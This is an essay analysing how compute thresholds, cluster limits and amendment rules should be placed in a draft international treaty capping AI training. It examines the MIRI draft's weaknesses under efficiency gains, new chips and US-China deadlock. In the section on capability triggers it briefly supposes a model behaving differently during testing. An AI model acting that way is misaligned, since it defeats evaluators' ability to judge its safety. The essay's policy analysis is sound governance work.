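*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a cap, tested emergency plans, and negotiations on an agency to enforce the treaty. Leaving the threshold open makes such a draft easier to support but postpones the hardest part of the negotiation.

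The conditional AI safety treaty proposed in 2025 would require audits, not impose a ban, above its compute threshold. National AI safety institutes could pause a project if they found its risks unacceptable. The parties could reasonably let the institutes adjust the threshold as well.

A framework convention, the model that Villalobos and Maas favour, would set out general duties and leave the numbers to later protocols. States could join early without accepting a compute limit. But they might never agree on a protocol that sets the limit, or the countries that matter most might not join it.

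### Six limits in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most useful specimen because it has both specific numbers and a procedure for changing them. Its six main limits are these:

| Limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | No one may conduct a larger training run. |
| 10^23 FLOP | No one may conduct a larger post-training run. |
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need a report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. |
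| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in monitored facilities. |
| 28 nanometres | Chips made with this manufacturing process or a more advanced one count as "advanced", which restricts their sale to countries outside the agreement. |
| 25 Gbit/s | Chips on separate machines count as one cluster if the connections between the machines are faster than this in total. |

The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them openly. An agreement cannot stop people from using those models, but the 10^23 FLOP limit is meant to prevent large modifications.

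The cluster limit is a compromise between safety and intrusion. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, although MIRI's *Summary* compares that number to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. The limit is also twice what the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called clearly safe. The draft's commentary explains the 25 Gbit/s figure by noting that internet connections outside data centres are slower.

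*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts all six numbers in its articles. It says this is for clarity and to make the text feel more concrete, and that a real treaty plausibly would not include such details. It also describes the numbers as guesses and says its writers are not well versed in international law, so it would be unfair to treat the placement as their considered advice to negotiators.

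The draft leaves some definitions to annexes that nobody has written yet, including the precise definition of an AI chip and the full list of chip-making equipment. A legislature voting on it would see that the cluster limit is 16, but not exactly which chips count towards it.

### Who can change them

Under Article III of the November 2025 draft, the technical body proposes changes to definitions and inspection methods through its Director-General. The Executive Council, whose members are the United States and China, decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General's 30-day emergency power covers the FLOP limits, the cluster size and the boundaries of banned research.

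Two points in this procedure need clarifying. The draft doesn't require an emergency change to make a limit stricter, though that is clearly the intention. It also doesn't make clear what happens if a government fails to respond to a change. An emergency change needs the Council's approval to continue, so it ends if a government does nothing. For ordinary changes the draft mainly describes a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a government acts against it. Parties could disagree about whether an unanswered proposal has changed the ceiling.

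The revision procedure in Article XIV is a larger problem, because amendments to the articles take effect once the Executive Council reaches consensus, and other parties have no vote. They may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Suppose Japan joined when the ceiling was 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could raise it to 10^26, or abolish it, without Japan's consent. Japan could leave only after 12 months' notice, and during that time it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

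In this draft, moving a number from an article to an annex would make little difference, because the same two governments control both. A drafter who wants the articles to protect other states has to change the amendment rule first.

The book's online version distributes power differently, by letting any single party block an amendment. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, any party can propose an amendment, which the parties consider if a third of them support doing so. Every party must then accept it. Alternatively, the Council can recommend an amendment, which passes if no party rejects it within 90 days.

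Yet as few as six votes could change the ceiling. The online version has a Council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. *If Anyone Builds It* sets the quorum at two thirds and lets a simple majority of those present and voting change a threshold if 24 hours of discussion produce no consensus. The ten elected members could form a quorum on their own, so six of them could raise or lower the ceiling with neither the United States nor China present, which neither country is likely to accept.

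The online version also makes exceptions harder to grant than a general increase. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the Council needs a two-thirds majority to let, say, a medical project exceed 10^24 FLOP, but only a simple majority to raise the ceiling for everyone. A company that failed to get an exception could reasonably ask for a general increase instead.

### How the limits depend on one another

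The cluster limit supports the training limits by exempting only clusters that should be too slow for a forbidden run. The time a cluster needs is

t = F / (N × s × u),

where F is the number of operations, N is the number of H100-equivalents, s is the speed of one H100-equivalent and u is the share of that speed the chips actually achieve. In 16-bit arithmetic s is 990 trillion operations per second. With 16 chips at half their rated speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 15 days and 10^24 takes about four years.

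The answer depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast as in 16-bit, and get 7.3 days and two years. Some newer chips also support 4-bit arithmetic. Because total processing performance adjusts for bit length, a chip that is four times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic counts as the same number of H100-equivalents in either format.

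| Format, at half speed | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit | 4 days | 37 days | 1 year |

The middle column shows a weakness in the draft. The draft's commentary says that reaching the "prohibited training threshold" on an unmonitored cluster would be somewhat impractical, but it bases this on 10^24 FLOP, and the post-training limit is ten times lower. The owner of 16 H100s could exceed that lower limit in about ten weeks by post-training an openly released model with 8-bit arithmetic. The run would be illegal, since the draft forbids prohibited training on exempt chips too, but no inspector would be monitoring those chips.

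Lowering the ceiling makes this problem worse. If the parties cut it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, an exempt cluster could reach it in 73 days instead of two years. To restore the two years, they would have to reduce the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the new limit would equal about 5 to 16 of them. With a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, the matching cluster limit would be 0.16 H100-equivalents, or roughly one ordinary computer.

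The counting rule also affects the result. Under the draft's rule, an 8-bit operation counts in full. If a council counted operations only at their 16-bit equivalent, the ceiling would in effect double for 8-bit runs and quadruple for 4-bit runs.

The draft also leaves unclear whether consecutive post-training runs on the same model add up. It bans any such run above 10^23 FLOP, so a developer could perform five runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP and claim that each was within the limit. Inspectors could answer that the five were really one run, but adding a sentence that applies the limit to each model's cumulative total would settle the question.

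### Where to put each number

The following allocation keeps the two-member council, because the two leading AI powers would probably insist on a veto, but it limits what they can do alone. They may set the ceiling within a range fixed in the articles. Going outside that range requires an amendment that the other parties also ratify. If the two cannot agree on a ceiling, it falls by a factor of three each year until it reaches the bottom of the range.

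| Number | Place | Main reason | Best case for another place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for the ceiling, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Article | Legislatures need to know the most and the least they may have to accept. | Annex: efficiency gains may make even the lower end too high. |
| Current ceiling, at first 10^24 FLOP | Annex, by council decision | It will probably need to change every year. | Article: states that close data centres want certainty about their rivals. |
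| Post-training limit, 10^23 FLOP | Annex, in the same vote | It should fall with the ceiling. | Article: existing models offer the easiest way around the ban. |
| Approval threshold, 10^22 FLOP | Annex, by council decision | Inspectors' workload and the capability of small models will change. | Article: universities need a protected area for research. |
| Counting rule and H100-equivalent | Annex that only an amendment can loosen | A change here affects all the other compute limits. | Technical body: new number formats appear often. |
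| 16 H100-equivalents | Annex, in the same vote as the ceiling | The two limits work only as a pair. | Article: it decides whose property inspectors may enter. |
| 28 nanometres | Annex, by tacit acceptance | Manufacturing processes change, and their names are a poor guide to performance. | Article: it restricts trade in ordinary chips. |
| 25 Gbit/s | Technical body | It depends on network technology and training methods. | Annex: a much lower figure could affect small firms and homes. |

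The current ceiling is the hardest number to place. A government that has shut down part of its AI industry would rather fix the ceiling at 10^24 in an article, but the range already prevents the council from going above 10^24. A fixed number would also rule out reductions, which the parties will need as algorithms improve.

Under Article IV of the draft, either the American or the Chinese inspector can refuse a training run above the approval threshold, so in practice licensing begins there. This makes the threshold riskier to delegate than a reporting duty, which a technical body could safely adjust. A university with 16 H100s reaches the threshold within one or two weeks of training. If the council lowered it tenfold, foreign inspectors could stop a project that needed only a day or so on the same machines. An article should therefore state that the council may require reports, but not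 approval, for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

The alternative of setting the cluster limit in an article also has some merit. Reducing the limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents would bring many more owners under inspection, and courts in some countries might require compensation for chips that the state moves or seizes. Scher and colleagues mention the US constitutional rule on compensation. A lower bound in the national implementing law could protect owners, provided the legislature understands that this bound also limits how far the training ceiling can usefully fall.

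Emergency changes need a different rule too. The Director-General should only be able to tighten a limit, by at most a factor of ten and at most once a year. The change would last until the next annual review unless both council members voted to end it. This would give one official considerable power over two governments, and they might refuse it. But under the draft's 30-day rule, a single government can restore the old ceiling by ignoring the evidence for a month.

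The technical body can keep control of purely practical numbers, such as the 90-day interval for updating chip registers and the 14 days' notice before a chip transfer. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country belongs in an annex, because a technical body that could raise it would be deciding how much intrusion a state must accept.

### Adding a capability trigger

Scher and colleagues preferred compute to capability because a developer can estimate it before training. Compute also suits a treaty between rivals because inspectors can estimate it from the chips used and how long they ran, without agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

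The draft nevertheless uses capability in two places. If monitoring of an approved run shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs. It can also test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits need revision. The draft sets no numerical threshold for either power, so a government whose project is paused could claim that the tests were a pretext.

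Under a better trigger, if a permitted model passed a listed test for a dangerous ability, the article would require similar runs to stop and the council to vote on a lower ceiling within 30 days. The technical body would maintain the tests and pass marks, because a benchmark named in the treaty could become useless within a year or two. It would have to publish any new pass mark before applying it, so that it could not invent one to stop a particular developer.

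The best objection is that a pass mark can halt an expensive project, so it matters as much as the ceiling. That justifies letting the council overturn a pass mark, but not fixing it in an annex. Whatever the pass mark, the rule should also require retesting. According to the draft's commentary, a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test. A model that passed inspection in March might then score too high to pass in September, without any further training.

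Drafters should use the trigger only to tighten limits. A low score is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have missed the best way to use the model or the model may have behaved differently during testing.

### A tenfold gain in efficiency

The first test of this allocation is a discovery that cuts the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of ten. A discovery of that size is plausible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute requirement 7.2-fold, about two years' worth of progress at the time.

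The arrangement works fairly well for the training ceiling. The Director-General can lower it to 10^23 FLOP the same day and cut the post-training limit tenfold. The approval threshold can stay at 10^22 FLOP, but the post-training limit is now also 10^22, so there is no longer a range of post-training that inspectors could approve.

The cluster limit is hard to lower quickly. It should fall to 1.6 H100-equivalents, but somebody then has to find and move all the clusters between 1.6 and 16. The draft allows 120 days even for the first round of consolidation, when the clusters are larger and easier to find. In 120 days, 16 H100s at half speed can perform about 8 × 10^22 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.6 × 10^23 in 8-bit. An owner who started running them on the day of the announcement could pass the new ceiling before the inspectors' deadline.

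The parties might also be slow to notice the discovery. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so monitored models would not show the benefit of a new method. Researchers would be more likely to find it in smaller runs, which nobody has to report. The technical body could test new methods at small scale, but that is research the agreement tries to suppress. The draft also gives researchers a confidential way to report accidental discoveries, which is a less risky source of warning but depends on their honesty.

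### A new type of chip

Suppose a company develops an AI chip that calculates with analogue signals and can be made with a 40-nanometre process. The draft defines AI chips as a subset of "advanced" chips, which are those made with a process of 28 nanometres or better. The new chip therefore falls outside the rules on production, sale and storage, even if it is faster than an H100. The processing score is also hard to apply to it, because an analogue signal has no obvious bit length.

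The training ceiling would still apply in law, because it covers training runs on any hardware. But inspectors would have to agree on how many floating-point operations an analogue calculation counts as. That could take months, and the manufacturer would have most of the relevant data.

Under the proposed allocation, the technical body could add the chip to the annex by name while experts worked out a conversion rate, and the change would take effect unless enough states objected. An article could make this easier by defining an AI chip by what it can do, with the 28-nanometre figure as only one way to qualify. This is close to the draft's current approach. According to its commentary, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and a cluster's total computing capacity is the preferred measure.

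Monitors at the leading chip factories would not see a product made elsewhere on older equipment. The first sign of it would probably come from the market, perhaps through a manufacturer's advertising, a customer or a whistleblower. If a government developed the product in secret, the parties might never learn of it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis offers little help here because it excludes consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors.

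### Deadlock between the United States and China

Suppose the two governments stop cooperating, perhaps over Taiwan, but neither withdraws. Under the November 2025 draft, the written limits stay as they are. But either country's inspectors can refuse to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP, so the ceiling for lawful training could immediately drop a hundredfold. An emergency cut would lapse after 30 days, and neither power would face a challenge inspection, because the council must approve each one by consensus and each power can veto an inspection of itself.

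So law-abiding developers would face stricter limits just as secret projects became safer from inspection. Companies that could no longer get approval would press their governments to leave the agreement.

Under the proposed schedule, the ceiling would keep falling without a vote, to a third of its original level after one year and a ninth after two. To keep pace, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 and then to fewer than 2. Listing those numbers in an annex would not make either country enforce them. Permitted research could at least continue if approval were automatic whenever an inspector gave no technical reason for refusal within 30 days. The online version similarly treats 30 days without a response from its agency as approval, although the agency can extend the period.

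The parties would notice a deadlock immediately, because chip registers would arrive late, inspectors would wait for visas and the council would stop adopting decisions. They would find it much harder to tell whether either side was using the interruption to train a forbidden model. The online version makes a six-member majority possible, which would avoid the deadlock in the council, but an outvoted superpower would still have to choose whether to obey or leave.

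### Commercial pressure to loosen the limits

A company that wants a larger run has little chance of changing the top of the range, because that takes an amendment, so it will seek an exception, which the draft makes easier to get. Unless a council member objects, the technical body can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities the Director-General considers safe. The draft sets no upper limit for these runs.

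Some exceptions are worth having, such as one for a model that predicts the effects of medicines, which may pose little danger even if it needs a great deal of compute. But a company could present a general model as a medical one, and each government might tolerate the other's exceptions in return for its own. After a few years, the largest AI projects in the world could all be lawfully exceeding the ceiling.

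The wording proposed for national approval treats any decision to permit a run above 10^24 FLOP as an amendment, which would close this route. It would also make every large medical project wait for ratification in dozens of countries. A more workable article would allow exceptions up to 10^25 FLOP for models with a narrow purpose and require an amendment above that. Each exception should expire after a year and appear in a public register with its purpose and FLOP.

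The parties could also use that register to notice the pressure. If the number of exceptions grew, or if they covered a growing share of total training compute, the ceiling would be losing its effect. Lobbying over the counting rule would be harder to spot because it would look like technical work. Each proposed change to the rule should therefore come with a calculation of the largest run it would permit, as measured by the old rule.

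### Danger below the limit

In the last test, the technical body finds that a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP can help a user with little training produce a dangerous virus. The model is well below the ceiling, and its developer has complied with every rule.

The capability trigger works here because the model was large enough to need approval. The technical body can stop similar runs, and the council has to vote on a lower ceiling. If the article also bans keeping such a system, the owner must delete the model.

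A second developer might claim that its run is lawful because it stays under the ceiling. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, but it does not specify whether training below them can still break the general ban. Article I forbids activities that advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", and a lawyer could read those words as referring to the numerical limits. The draft could remove this doubt with one sentence stating that compliance with a numerical limit is no defence to a breach of Article I. To cover the virus model, which is dangerous but far from superintelligent, the general ban would also have to include other catastrophic capabilities.

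If the dangerous model took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, neither the approval system nor the technical body's routine tests would find it. The parties would depend on an incident, a published result or an informant to learn of it.

### The first clause to fail

The exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents would fail first, and it is inadequate against the post-training limit from the first day. A council can easily replace an outdated ceiling or add a new chip to a list, but lowering the exemption is harder because inspectors then have to find smaller and more numerous machines. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

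The parties could strengthen it in two ways. They could start with a lower limit, and the draft's commentary suggests that eight H100-equivalents might become necessary. A limit of eight would double the times in the table, so a forbidden post-training run in 8-bit arithmetic would take about five months. They could also register every sale of an H100-class chip, which the draft does not require. Registration would reveal a buyer who was assembling a cluster, but not the use of chips sold before the agreement.

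The parties would probably notice the failure late and indirectly. A modified version of an openly released model might appear with abilities that small-scale training could not explain. Sales records might show many small purchases by related companies. A government or a company that kept its model secret would give neither sign.

The annex should therefore require the technical body to publish each year how long an exempt cluster would need to reach each training limit in the fastest usable number format. If any of these times fell below a year, the council would have to vote on the cluster limit, the training limit or both. With the numbers in the November 2025 draft and 8-bit arithmetic, the post-training limit would trigger that vote at the first meeting.
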